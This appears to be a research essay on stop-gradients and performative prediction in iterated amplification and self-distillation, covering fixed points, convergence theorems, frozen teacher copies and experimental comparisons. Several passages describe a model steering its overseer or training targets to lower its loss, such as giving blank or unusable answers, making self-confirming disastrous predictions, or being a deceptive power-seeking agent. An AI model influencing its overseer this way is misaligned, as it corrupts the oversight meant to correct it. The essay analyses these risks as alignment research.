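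Full optimisation also favours some accurate predictions over others. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would prove correct once readers had reacted to it. All three forecasts are stable. Their squared-error losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster that counts its own influence would rather make a run very likely or very unlikely than predict 60 percent. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post by Treutlein and Hudson, explains this with a betting analogy. A trader who holds many shares that pay out if a candidate wins may buy more at a small loss if the purchase itself makes victory more likely.

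Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, concludes that a good predictor should actively steer events. The paper describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 percent, and one percentage point below it for higher forecasts. A forecaster who alternates between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average, and practically no test on the data would expose an error. Yet this forecaster's squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible, while always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would give 0.01.

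That makes sense when prediction serves a further aim, such as curing the disease that a doctor predicts. But in this example, the doctor can achieve low loss at either extreme, whether the patient recovers or dies. Perdomo accepts that the choice of loss should depend on the prediction's goals, but an imitation loss includes no such goal. An overseer who always says "yes" and one who always says "no" score equally well on it, regardless of which transit design is better.

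### When the two notions agree

The theorem about random patterns of influence covers only interior fixed points. It does not cover an overseer who always gives the same answer to the same question with the same help, because one answer then has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. The theorem's conclusion can fail for such an overseer, and it does fail in an idealised form of amplification.

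Assume that the overseer is deterministic in this sense, and that repeatedly splitting any question into subquestions eventually leads to ones the overseer answers without help. Assume also that the model has enough capacity to learn any set of answers, and that every question and subquestion appears in training.

HCH, the infinite tree of humans consulting humans, gives exactly the answer that the overseer gives after consulting HCH, so its loss is zero. Zero is the lowest possible loss, so HCH is optimal. It is also stable, because no other model can do better on the targets that the overseer produces by consulting HCH.

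No model other than HCH is stable or optimal. An optimal model must have zero loss, since HCH does. A stable model must also have zero loss, because its targets are deterministic and a sufficiently capable model could match them perfectly. On the smallest questions, any model with zero loss must give the overseer's unaided answers, which do not depend on the model. On questions one level up, the overseer gets the same help from the model as it would from HCH, so it gives the same answer as HCH, and the model must match it. By induction, the model agrees with HCH on every question.

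Under these assumptions, the blank-string model is neither stable nor optimal, because its blank replies incur a loss, while HCH incurs none on any input. More generally, influencing the overseer can never reduce the total loss by more than the stable model's total loss, because losses cannot be negative. If developers can bring the stable model's loss close to zero through honest imitation, any other strategy can reduce it only slightly.

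The assumption that subquestions appear in training is easy to overlook, but without it a model can be stable and optimal yet useless as an assistant. Suppose the developers train only on the final verdicts and never score the model's answers about cost. The model could then leave every cost question blank, learn the verdicts that the overseer writes unaided, and have zero loss. A stop-gradient would not help, because the update would not favor a useful reply over a blank one.

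### Random answers, small models and circular questions

A human overseer given the same task twice will rarely write the same paragraph, so even a perfect imitator has some loss. Part of that loss may depend on the help the overseer received.

Suppose the overseer, when asked without help whether riders would prefer the first design, answers "yes" 60 percent of the time. To decide the main question of whether the first design is better, the overseer asks the model what riders would prefer and repeats its answer. An accurate model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 to both questions and has a loss of 0.24 on each, for a total of 0.48. A model that always answers "yes" about riders has a loss of 0.40 on that question. But the overseer then always answers "yes" to the main question too, which the model can predict with no loss, so its total is only 0.40. The chain of questions ends and the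 model can express any probability, so the overseer's randomness alone makes the optimal model differ from the stable one. With a stop-gradient, the model's answer about riders is trained only to match the overseer's own answers about riders, so it stays at 0.6.

Stable and optimal imitators can differ when the model has too little capacity, even if the overseer is deterministic. Suppose the overseer always puts the total cost of a design at 10 million dollars, and works out the city's share by asking the model for the total and halving it. A capable model answers 10 and 5, matching both targets. A model too small to tell the two questions apart must give the same answer, x, to both, so its targets are 10 and x/2. If it treats those targets as fixed, its best answer is their average. The stable imitator therefore answers about 6.7, where x equals that average, and its squared errors add up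 to about 22.2. The optimal imitator takes into account its effect on the second target and answers 8, which reduces the total to 20.

The stable model in this case matches neither of its targets, so it is not a fixed point. The proof that stable predictions are accurate does not apply to it, because the model could not choose its answers freely. The optimal model also gives the overseer a better estimate of the total, 8 rather than 6.7 when the total is 10. So the influence term does not always make a model less helpful. It rewards outputs that make the targets easier for the model to match, whether those outputs help the overseer more or, like the blank string, give no help.

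Circular questions cause a different problem. Suppose the overseer answers a question by asking the model and repeating its answer. Every probability p that the model assigns to "yes" is then self-confirming, and so stable. The expected squared-error loss is p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so full optimisation produces a certain answer but not necessarily the right one. If the overseer instead contradicts the model, saying "no" when p is at least one half and "yes" otherwise, no prediction is stable. Perdomo and colleagues use this case to show that retraining can make the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. An optimal prediction still exists, at p = 0.5 with a loss of 0.25.

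The definition of HCH has the same gap. In the discussion under *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader called cousin_it suggested that the tree might settle on a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Because this answer would reproduce itself perfectly, it would have zero loss and be both stable and optimal, so neither definition would exclude it. Christiano, replying as paulfchristiano (2018), agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined when questions can form cycles. He wrote that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

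Another reader, Vaniver, proposed that each human in the tree pass along a record of how the question had been split so far. A human who noticed that question A depended on B, B on C, and C on A could then break the cycle or report back that they could not solve the subproblem.

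## Whether training settles, and on which answers

Training with a stop-gradient can settle on a stable model, but it may never reach one, and if several exist, it can settle on only one of them. Perdomo and colleagues study two ways of looking for a stable model. In *repeated retraining*, which resembles the rounds of iterated amplification, developers train each model until its loss stops falling, then collect new targets. In *repeated gradient descent*, they collect new targets after every gradient step. Both procedures hold the targets fixed during the update.

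For a single yes-or-no question and a strictly proper loss, if the model says "yes" with probability p in one round of retraining, the overseer's probability of "yes" is f(p), and the model says "yes" with that probability in the next round. For the overseer who listens half the time, f(p) is 0.3 + 0.5p. A model that starts at p = 0 moves to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, approaching 0.6. Its distance from 0.6 halves every round and is below 0.001 after ten rounds.

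A gradient step moves p only part of the way towards f(p). With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the same model moves from 0 to 0.06, 0.114 and 0.163, covering a tenth of the remaining distance each time.

### When the rounds converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the targets, the most they can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. The *smoothness* β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change per unit change in the parameters or the target. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss has in any direction. Retraining each of two models for one round would shrink the distance between them to at most this fraction of what it was.

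In the example, p is the only parameter, and the overseer's probability of "yes" shifts by 0.5 per unit change in p, so ε = 0.5. The gradient of the squared error (p − y)² is 2(p − y), which changes by 2 per unit change in either p or y, so β = 2. The curvature is also 2, so γ = 2. The ratio is 0.5, so the distance to 0.6 halves every round.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that repeated gradient descent has the same threshold. It converges below a ratio of 1 if the steps are small enough, but at 1 or above, in some cases it fails whatever the step sizes.

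The curvature of the loss matters even when the model has almost no influence on the overseer. Suppose the overseer says "yes" 51 percent of the time when the model predicts "no" with certainty, and 49 percent of the time when it predicts "yes" with certainty. Under squared error, retraining settles near a predicted probability of 0.5 almost at once. Under absolute error, the expected loss is linear in the predicted probability, so the model does best by predicting the more common answer with certainty. If it predicts "yes", the overseer says "no" slightly more often, so retraining switches the model to "no". The overseer then says "yes" slightly more often, and the model alternates forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such cycles can occur at any positive sensitivity if the loss is not strongly convex.

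Developers could add curvature with a penalty on large parameters, but the penalty also changes the answer that training converges to. Adding p² to the squared error in the half-listening example makes the best response f/2 instead of f. The distance to the final answer now shrinks to a quarter of its previous size each round, but training converges to p = 0.2, where the overseer says "yes" 40 percent of the time.

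The condition also doesn't account for the direction of the overseer's response. Suppose an overseer reads one answer from the model and always writes the opposite, so that f(p) = 1 − p. Retraining from p = 0 gives 1, 0, 1 and so on. Gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 give 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, approaching the fixed point at 0.5. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, for yes-or-no predictions, retraining converges near a fixed point if the slope of f is between −1 and 1, while sufficiently small gradient steps need only a slope below 1. Training less in each round can therefore help when the overseer overreacts against the model.

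Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compared updating the data source after every training example with waiting for many examples. In their experiments, frequent updates generally worked better when the model had little influence on the data, and waiting worked better when it had more. They had in mind companies that have plenty of data but find it expensive to release a model. The reverse is probably true with a human overseer, since every target takes human time and giving the overseer a new model is easy.

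None of these theorems covers large language models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong.

### No stable model, or none that anyone can find

A fixed point exists for a single yes-or-no question if the overseer's probability of "yes" changes continuously with the model's probability, p. The overseer's probability cannot be lower than the model's at p = 0 or higher at p = 1, so the two must be equal for some value of p. If the overseer's probability jumps, there may be no fixed point. For example, there is none when the overseer says "no" if p is at least one half and "yes" otherwise.

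Such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and where graduation rates jump at that threshold. An overseer who double-checks the model's cost estimate only when it exceeds the budget would create a similar jump.

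Even when a stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that finding even an approximately stable model becomes *PPAD-complete* once εβ/γ passes 1, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is true even for squared error and targets that respond linearly to the model. For that loss, εβ/γ is the steepest slope of the response. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method based on retraining needs exponentially many rounds.

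A single yes-or-no question is never this hard, because one can find the crossing by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The problem can become this hard when many answers depend on one another, which is closer to the situation of a model advising on thousands of related questions. But these are worst cases, and an actual overseer's responses may be much easier to deal with.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms* avoids both problems by not requiring a single model. An online algorithm updates its model as each new observation arrives. It has *no regret* if its average loss eventually falls to that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight and scored on the same observations. The paper proves that if developers keep every version a no-regret algorithm produces and pick one at random for each use, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have a lower average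 loss on the targets the mixture produces. The proof assumes nothing about how the targets respond, because no-regret algorithms have no regret even against an opponent who picks each observation after seeing the current model.

One such algorithm retrains on all the targets collected so far, instead of only the latest ones. For squared error and a single probability, the paper's bound on how far the mixture is from stability works out to (1 + ln T)/T after T rounds, which is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

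The overseer who contradicts the model shows the limits of the guarantee. If the first target is "yes", retraining on all past targets gives predictions of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, which converge to one half. The overseer says "yes" about half the time, so no constant prediction would have done better on those targets. But the overseer always says "no" when the model predicts 0.5 and "yes" when it predicts 0.43, so the model is off by about a half every time, even though it is right on average.

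Treutlein and Hudson define regret more strictly. They compare the model with a rival predictor that can change its predictions every round and knows the overseer's current probabilities. They prove that, if the overseer responds continuously, a model has no regret exactly when the average gap between its predictions and the overseer's probabilities shrinks to zero. The gap can't shrink to zero with the contradicting overseer, because every prediction differs from the overseer's probability by at least one half.

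The 2026 result also extends to targets that depend on the whole history of models. This is useful because a human overseer remembers earlier help, and their trust in the model may rise or fall. For these targets, the guarantee applies to the sequence of models as a whole. The paper presents its result as an explanation of why ordinary learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops, but the algorithms it relies on have guarantees only for convex losses.

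### Several self-confirming answers

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all prove accurate, publishing the forecast p changes the probability of a run to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The three fixed points of f are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where its slope is 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 respectively. Since the slope is above 1 only at 0.6, a forecast slightly away from 0.6 moves further off with every round, while one near 0.1 or 0.9 moves closer to it.

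Suppose two newspapers start with forecasts of 55 and 65 percent and retrain on what their readers do. After 13 rounds, the forecasts are at 12 and 87 percent. Any forecast that starts below 60 percent ends at 10 percent, and any that starts above it ends at 90 percent. Small gradient steps lead to the same endpoints more slowly. A forecaster that starts at exactly 60 percent stays there only if it learns from exact probabilities, because the randomness in actual bank runs would soon push it to one side.

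The slope at 0.6 is above 1, so this example breaks the convergence condition. Training still converges, but without the guarantee of a single answer. Which of the two remaining answers it reaches matters a great deal to depositors, but the stop-gradient does not determine this. It depends on the starting forecast, the learning rate and chance variation in the early observations.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, among accurate forecasts of a yes-or-no event, either the lowest or the highest always scores best. Stop-gradient training does not favour either. For example, if f crossed the diagonal five times instead of three, training could settle at the middle crossing, whereas maximising the score would always lead to one of the outer two.

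### Questions that end and questions that circle

In iterated amplification, the number of fixed points depends largely on whether chains of subquestions end. A question has depth 0 if the overseer answers it without help, depth 1 if the overseer asks the model only questions of depth 0, and so on. We again assume that the model can learn any set of answers and that training covers every question.

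The targets for questions of depth 0 never change, so the model matches them after one round. From then on, the help the overseer gets with each question of depth 1 stays the same. Those targets therefore stop changing too, and the model matches them after the second round. By induction, the model matches the overseer on questions of depth d after d + 1 rounds, so retraining reaches the only fixed point from any starting model.

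This argument holds however strongly the overseer reacts to the model. The overseer could even copy the model's answer about riders into the verdict on the transit designs, because the answer about riders doesn't depend on the verdict. The argument also holds when the overseer's answers are random, as long as the model can learn their probabilities.

Errors can grow large even when the number of rounds is fixed. Suppose the overseer estimates a cost by adding three estimates from the model, and distillation adds an error of up to 1,000 dollars to every answer. The error can then reach 1,000 dollars at depth 0, 4,000 at depth 1, 13,000 at depth 2 and 40,000 at depth 3.

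The argument also fails if the model is too small to tell questions apart, because shared parameters can make the answers depend on each other in a circle even when the chain of questions ends. Suppose the overseer always puts the yearly running cost of a design at 10 million dollars, and works out the four-year cost by asking the model for the yearly cost and multiplying by four. A model that must give the same answer x to both questions has targets of 10 and 4x, and its best response is their average, 5 + 2x. If it starts at 10, retraining takes it to 25, 55 and 115, and it never settles. The only stable answer is a running cost of minus 5 million dollars.

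If the questions themselves are circular, training may not push the model towards any particular answer. When the overseer only repeats the model's reply to the same question, the average gradient is zero everywhere, so a model that starts at p = 0.6 does not move on average. Sampled targets still move it at random, and with a constant learning rate it eventually drifts to one end. It becomes certain of "yes" with probability 0.6 and of "no" with probability 0.4, regardless of which answer is correct.

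A little independent judgment from the overseer restores a single answer, but training may approach it slowly. Suppose the overseer repeats the model 99 percent of the time and otherwise says "yes" with probability 0.6. The only fixed point is 0.6, but a model that starts out never saying "yes" reaches a probability of only 0.38 after 100 rounds of retraining. Small biases also build up. If every round makes the model 0.1 percentage points too likely to say "yes", it settles at 0.7 instead of 0.6. Developers who want the overseer's judgment to determine the answers therefore need overseers who use it fairly often.

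### When the stable answer has the highest loss

Miller and colleagues show that retraining a model until it stops changing can lead to the worst possible loss. In their example, a model with parameter θ produces the target εθ, and the loss on a target z is −βθz + γθ²/2. If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to zero. But the model's loss on the targets it produces is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. The gap between the loss at zero and the lowest possible loss grows as the permitted range of θ widens. The same happens whenever εβ/γ is between one half and 1, a range in which retraining is guaranteed to converge.

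The yes-or-no case has the same threshold. Suppose the overseer repeats the model's answer three quarters of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Then f(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p, and retraining converges to p = 0.5. The expected squared error is

0.25 − 0.5(p − 0.5)²

which is highest at exactly that point. A model that always says "yes", or always says "no", would halve the loss to 0.125.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the loss is for. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, and that criticism is reasonable when a bank loses money on a stable credit model. In distillation, though, the model at p = 0.5 imitates its overseer perfectly, and the other two models have a lower loss because they make the overseer more predictable.

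### Accurate predictions with bad consequences

Stuart Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* raises a more serious objection, that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. If publishing a forecast of a 90 percent chance of disaster would make the chance of disaster 90 percent, the forecast is perfectly accurate.

An oracle cannot act directly, but its prediction could lead people to do things they would never have considered otherwise. People may find this far-fetched because they expect the world with a prediction to resemble the world without it, but Armstrong points out that this assumes the prediction hardly changes behaviour. Armstrong thinks that whether a purely predictive AI would make such a prediction depends on two things. One is whether the AI could explore these exotic outcomes well enough to find a prediction that comes true. The other is how self-confirming they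 are compared with mundane outcomes, which he considers very hard to tell.

A stop-gradient removes one reason for the AI to look for exotic predictions, though it doesn't make them any less self-confirming. Treutlein and Hudson argue that an oracle with a stop-gradient is safer than one without, partly because it reports what it believes and partly because it doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point. An oracle that did optimise this choice would pursue the most predictable outcome even if it were disastrous. They concede that the search for a fixed point could itself lead to bad outcomes, and add that an oracle would be safer still if it only made predictions about things it cannot influence.

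The argument is convincing as a comparison, but the safety of an unchosen fixed point depends on which fixed points training is likely to reach. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that first forecasts a 65 percent chance of a run ends up with a near-certain run without aiming for one. A model that starts from ordinary human answers will probably settle on something fairly ordinary, since retraining reaches a distant fixed point only if the overseer's responses lead there step by step. Nobody has measured how often they would. In amplification, developers cannot restrict the model to questions whose answers it doesn't influence, because the overseer consults it in order to be influenced. They can, however, make sure that every chain of subquestions ends in ones the overseer answers without the model, so that the overseer's own answers, rather than the starting model, determine the fixed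 point.

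## How the overseer's copy of the model is held fixed in practice

In the first working version of iterated amplification, most chains of subquestions did end in ones that needed no help from the model. Christiano and colleagues built it in 2018 with four processes running in parallel:

1. An overseer answers sampled questions with the model's help. For each one, the overseer poses a subquestion, reads the model's answer, repeats this a fixed number of times and then gives a final answer. The system stores the whole transcript.
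2. A second network, the *human predictor*, learns from these transcripts which subquestion the overseer would ask next and what final answer the overseer would give.
3. The predictor takes the overseer's place and answers many more questions with the model's help. The system stores each question with its final answer.
4. The model learns to go from question to answer by ordinary supervised learning on the stored pairs.

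The predictor has to learn how the overseer reacts to the model's answers. Those answers change as the model improves, so the predictor keeps training. The model learns only from stored answers, so no gradient reaches the model through the predictor.

In the third process, the predictor consults a version of the model whose parameters are a running average over about 1,000 batches, rather than the current model. Training runs last 100,000 to 200,000 batches. Christiano and colleagues compare this *frozen copy* to the *target network* in Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning. Q-learning's targets also depend on the network's own estimates, so an estimate that is too high raises the targets for others, and the error can compound. Computing the targets from an older copy of the network slows this down.

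Christiano and colleagues write that averaging seemed to make training more stable in early experiments and did not slow it much, but they give no figures.

### Five puzzles with known answers

A hand-written program played the overseer in all five tasks. The model had to:

- apply a reshuffling of 64 items many times over,
- evaluate a variable at the end of a long series of assignments,
- add up a function over all inputs that fit a wildcard pattern,
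- find the distance between two points in a network, and
- find the root of the tree that contains a given point.

The system called the hand-written program between 6,000 times (for the assignments) and 24,000 times (for the distances), while ordinary supervised learning from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it took about twice as much computation per question. The two counts measure different things, since a call to the program shows how to split a question and a labelled example gives the answer to a hard one. They still support the main efficiency argument for the method, that learning to split a task can take far less supervision than learning to do it from examples.

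The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a model would make its overseer easier to match. Most of the tasks have one right answer. For example, to reshuffle the items ten times, the program asks the model for the result of five reshuffles and then for five more. If the overseer is deterministic and every chain of questions ends, a sufficiently capable model has only one stable solution, which is also optimal. Even with the full gradient, steering the targets would therefore have done little to reduce the loss.

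The distance task is a partial exception. To find the first step of a route, the program asks the model for that step, gets a second suggestion by either asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps the better of the two. The target for this question therefore depends on the model's own answers to the same question and is partly random.

When the model's answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the program returned a question mark, which became the model's target. Because question marks are easy to predict, Christiano and colleagues left them out of the accuracy score that decided when to move the model to larger puzzles. Otherwise a model could have advanced partly by giving its overseer unusable answers, much like the blank-string model. They did not report how often question marks appeared or whether the model's answers ever shifted the targets towards them. They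 also had no version trained with the influence term for comparison.

### Copy, average or current weights

Developers can copy the model at the start of a round, have the overseer consult the copy, and hold it fixed until the round ends. They can instead update the copy slowly, as a moving average of the model's weights. Or they can have the overseer consult the current model and block the gradient through the outputs it gives the overseer.

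Each option keeps the influence term out of an ordinary supervised update, but a fixed copy protects more robustly. The fixed copy produces all the help that the overseer reads during the round, so the model in training can't affect its current targets, and even a policy gradient could not reward it for doing so. If the overseer's help comes from the current weights instead, the model does affect its current targets and only the update ignores this, so a later switch to policy gradients could restore the influence term. A slow moving average is close to a fixed copy. If each update moves the average one thousandth of the way towards the current model, a change in the model at first shifts the targets only about a thousandth as much as it would with current weights.

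The fixed points are the same in all three cases. Once the model stops changing, its copy soon becomes identical to it, so the overseer produces targets using the same model that is being trained. A delay in updating the copy can change how fast training reaches a fixed point and whether it reaches one at all. If there are several stable fixed points, it can also change which one training reaches.

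Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, calculate how far each kind of copy lags behind the current model. A copy refreshed every M updates is (M − 1)/2 updates old on average. A moving average that takes a share α from the current model at every update has an average age of (1 − α)/α updates. The two lags are equal when α is about 2/(M + 1). If the moving average in the 2018 system gave each new version a weight of one thousandth, it lagged by about 1,000 batches, the same average lag as a copy refreshed every 2,000 batches.

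The delay slows training somewhat. Suppose the overseer who listens half the time trains a model that starts out never saying "yes". With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates raise the model's probability of "yes" to 0.39 if the overseer consults the current weights, to 0.27 if the copy stays fixed for all ten, and to 0.33 if the overseer consults a moving average with the same average age as the fixed copy. In all three cases, the probability then continues towards 0.6.

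Averaging the weights over training steps reduces noise. Each batch adds some randomness to the weight update, and an overseer that uses the current weights carries that randomness into the next targets. If the random errors in successive versions were independent, an average with α = 0.001 would shrink them about 45-fold. Successive versions are very similar, so their errors are correlated and the actual reduction is smaller.

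Averaging also helps with the overseer who always writes the opposite of what the model says. Retraining with a fresh copy each round never settles, but if the copy moves only a tenth of the way toward each newly trained model, its value goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and approaches 0.5.

### Blocking one side of a matching pair

Research on image recognition provides the clearest demonstration of what a stop-gradient can prevent. A program can learn useful features of photographs without labels by learning to describe two altered versions of one picture, such as two different crops, in the same way. But it can also make the descriptions match trivially by giving every picture the same one, which makes the description useless.

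*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) presented BYOL, a method that avoids this outcome in practice. One network produces a description of the first crop, and a small extra network, the *predictor*, uses it to predict a target network's output for the second crop. The target network's weights are a moving average of the first network's, and a stop-gradient keeps the update from changing the target to match the prediction.

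A simpler method, SimSiam, drops the average and uses the current weights on both sides. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) trained it with and without the stop-gradient and changed nothing else. The features learned with the stop-gradient gave 67.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, but accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, or chance level, when it was removed. The loss still reached its lowest possible value without the stop-gradient, because the network produced the same output for every picture.

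Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved a version of this result for a simple linear network. Without the stop-gradient, the weights shrink to zero as long as the pull towards zero does not fade. Removing the predictor while keeping the stop-gradient has the same effect. So the stop-gradient is necessary in this setting but not sufficient. The constant description is still a fixed point, since a constant prediction matches a constant target, and the predictor has to prevent training from reaching it.

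The moving average was optional but helpful. In Tian and colleagues' tests on a smaller set of photographs, it raised accuracy from 72.9 to 74.5 percent with a one-layer predictor and from 66.0 to 78.9 percent with a two-layer one.

A model that gives every image the same description is the closest anyone has come to reliably producing a model that answers every question with a blank string. Amplification is less exposed to this failure than these image methods because its targets don't come only from the model. If the overseer answers the simplest questions without the model's help, a model that gives every question the same answer can't match those answers.

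### A model that teaches itself

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra context. In two methods from January 2026, the teacher scores the student's own answers token by token, and the gradient is blocked on the teacher's side. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher feedback, such as the error message from a failed program or a correct solution from another of the student's attempts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives it an expert's worked example.

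The stop-gradient does not determine which weights the teacher should use, and several groups have compared the options. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. Its best accuracy in the first 90 steps was 36.1 percent with a live teacher (one that always has the student's current weights), 48.8 percent with a teacher fixed at the start of training, and 49.3 percent with an averaged one. A teacher that blends the current model's probabilities with the initial model's did best, at 50.6 percent. Training with the live teacher eventually diverged, even with the stop-gradient in place throughout.

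These figures are better evidence about stability than about programming skill. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) found that the method's gains carried over to unseen tests of the same programming problems but not to new problems.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same pattern with their expert examples, though they show it only in a graph. The fixed teacher was stable but weaker, the live teacher led to divergence, and the averaged teacher worked best. They suggest that small random changes in the student's probabilities passed into the teacher and returned to the student amplified. They also tested an estimator that credits early tokens for making later agreement easier, but it brought no measurable gain.

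Guo and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, on multiple-choice chemistry questions. When they refreshed the teacher at every step, they stopped the run after 16 steps because the student's answers had grown so long. Refreshing every second step gave 22.5 percent accuracy after 100 steps, and refreshing every 50 steps gave 75.5 percent, the best result. But when they extended training to 300 steps, accuracy with the 50-step refresh fell to zero in all three runs. In the run they examined most closely, the refresh at step 150 had copied the student during an unstable period. The teacher then reinforced the student's faults, and by step 189 the student was only repeating itself.

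*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) is the main counterexample. Training with a live teacher worked well, and the fixed teacher did worst. The method also penalises the student for moving too far from a separate reference model, which probably helps stabilise training, as a delayed teacher does elsewhere. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Comparison | Live teacher | Periodic copy | Moving average | Fixed at the start |
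|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues, programming, best of 90 steps | 36.1 | not tested | 49.3 | 48.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, chemistry, 100 steps | stopped early | 75.5 | 71.3 | 69.7 |
| Guo and colleagues, chemistry, 300 steps | not tested | 0.0 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, familiar kinds of question | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 76.3 |
| *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, unfamiliar kinds | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 57.9 |

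In these comparisons, the moving average is never far behind the best option and never fails outright. How slowly it should update depends on the task. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), which applies self-distillation to an image generator, an average that kept 99.9 percent of its old value at each update worked best. Keeping 99 percent was slightly worse, and keeping 90 percent was much worse.

Guo and colleagues conclude instead that the teacher needs periods of complete isolation from the student and that its age matters less. Their evidence is mixed. Over 100 steps, the 50-step copy beat an average of the same age. But a copy refreshed every 20 steps, which also has long periods of isolation, scored only 62.9 percent, below both the average and a copy refreshed every three steps. Over 300 steps, the average outlasted the 50-step copy.

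Their remedy is to refresh the teacher only when the student has clearly improved. At least 30 steps must have passed, the student's recent reward must exceed its level at the last refresh by 0.05, and its longest answers must not be too long compared with its average ones. Under these conditions the teacher was refreshed only three times in 300 steps, and the student reached 80.6 percent accuracy. When they removed the reward condition, accuracy again fell to zero. The reward came from an answer key, so agreeing with the teacher was not enough to trigger a refresh. Iterated amplification is meant for questions that have no answer key. If developers used agreement with the overseer as the reward instead, they would be choosing copies of the model partly by how predictable those copies had made the overseer.

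Robert and Qader (2026) argue in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, that a teacher that never changes also limits the student's performance, and that this limit comes from the fixed weights and not from the stop-gradient. Hübotter and colleagues found that with a regularised moving teacher, the student became more accurate than the initial teacher. The limit would be low in iterated amplification. If the overseer asks three subquestions and the copy never advances beyond the model from the first round, no target will reflect the work of more than four people.

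### Influence through the text

None of these experiments tested whether a student learns to make its teacher more predictable, but Hübotter and colleagues did measure how much a student's text can shift its teacher's answers towards its own. In one version of their method, the teacher saw the feedback and a correct solution. In another, it also saw the student's original attempt. Before training, they had each teacher write its own program and checked how often the program produced the same result as the student's attempt, such as the same error. The results matched 10 percent of the time when the teacher had not seen the attempt and 30 percent when it had.

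They then trained a student with each kind of teacher. The student whose teacher saw the attempts reached 44.5 percent accuracy, compared with 48.3 percent for the other, and its word choice became much less varied. Neither student received credit for influencing its teacher, but the teacher that saw the attempts tended to repeat what it had read, and its student learned from the result.

A student can still influence its training targets when its teacher's weights are fixed. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the initial model, and the update also treats the student's text as fixed. But the student writes new text at every step, and that text determines which passages the teacher scores next. In iterated amplification, developers therefore need to freeze the model whose outputs help the overseer, not only the network that predicts the overseer. Otherwise,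 the current model can keep shaping its own targets through the text the predictor reads.

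## What the trained model may pursue despite the stop-gradient

A stop-gradient limits what the training update gives a model credit for, and a frozen copy limits what the model can affect during a round, but neither determines how the trained model chooses its answers. Training keeps parameters that give a low loss on the training questions, and very different ways of choosing answers can do equally well on them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists what a language model trained only to predict text might turn out to be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. The paper adds that developers who know nothing else about such a model cannot safely use it for anything, because it could do anything on unfamiliar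 inputs.

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes *myopic training*, which rewards a model only for its present answer, from *myopic cognition*, in which the model reasons only about that answer. It makes this distinction because the training may produce the cognition but does not guarantee it.

### Thinking ahead without steering

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates at least three properties that people call "myopic". In one sense, a model is myopic if its calculations ignore the future entirely. Good predictors are not myopic in this sense, since predicting a chess player's next move requires working out how the opponent could respond. In another sense, a model is myopic if it gives no weight to the accuracy of its later predictions. Language models are not myopic in this sense either. Their calculations for later words use the internal results of earlier ones, and the gradient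 flows back through those connections, so training shapes the earlier calculations partly to help predict later words, even if this makes the current prediction somewhat less accurate.

The third property is *consequence-blindness*, which means choosing an output without regard to its effects. Training on text that humans have already written fits this description, because the model's prediction doesn't change the next word.

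An overseer needs the model to be consequence-blind, meaning that it doesn't choose its outputs for their effects. When a model estimates the costs of the two transit designs, it may consider the overseer's verdict on them, since the verdict may hint at what the overseer believes about costs. The model is trying to influence the overseer only if it chooses its estimate for the effect on the verdict.

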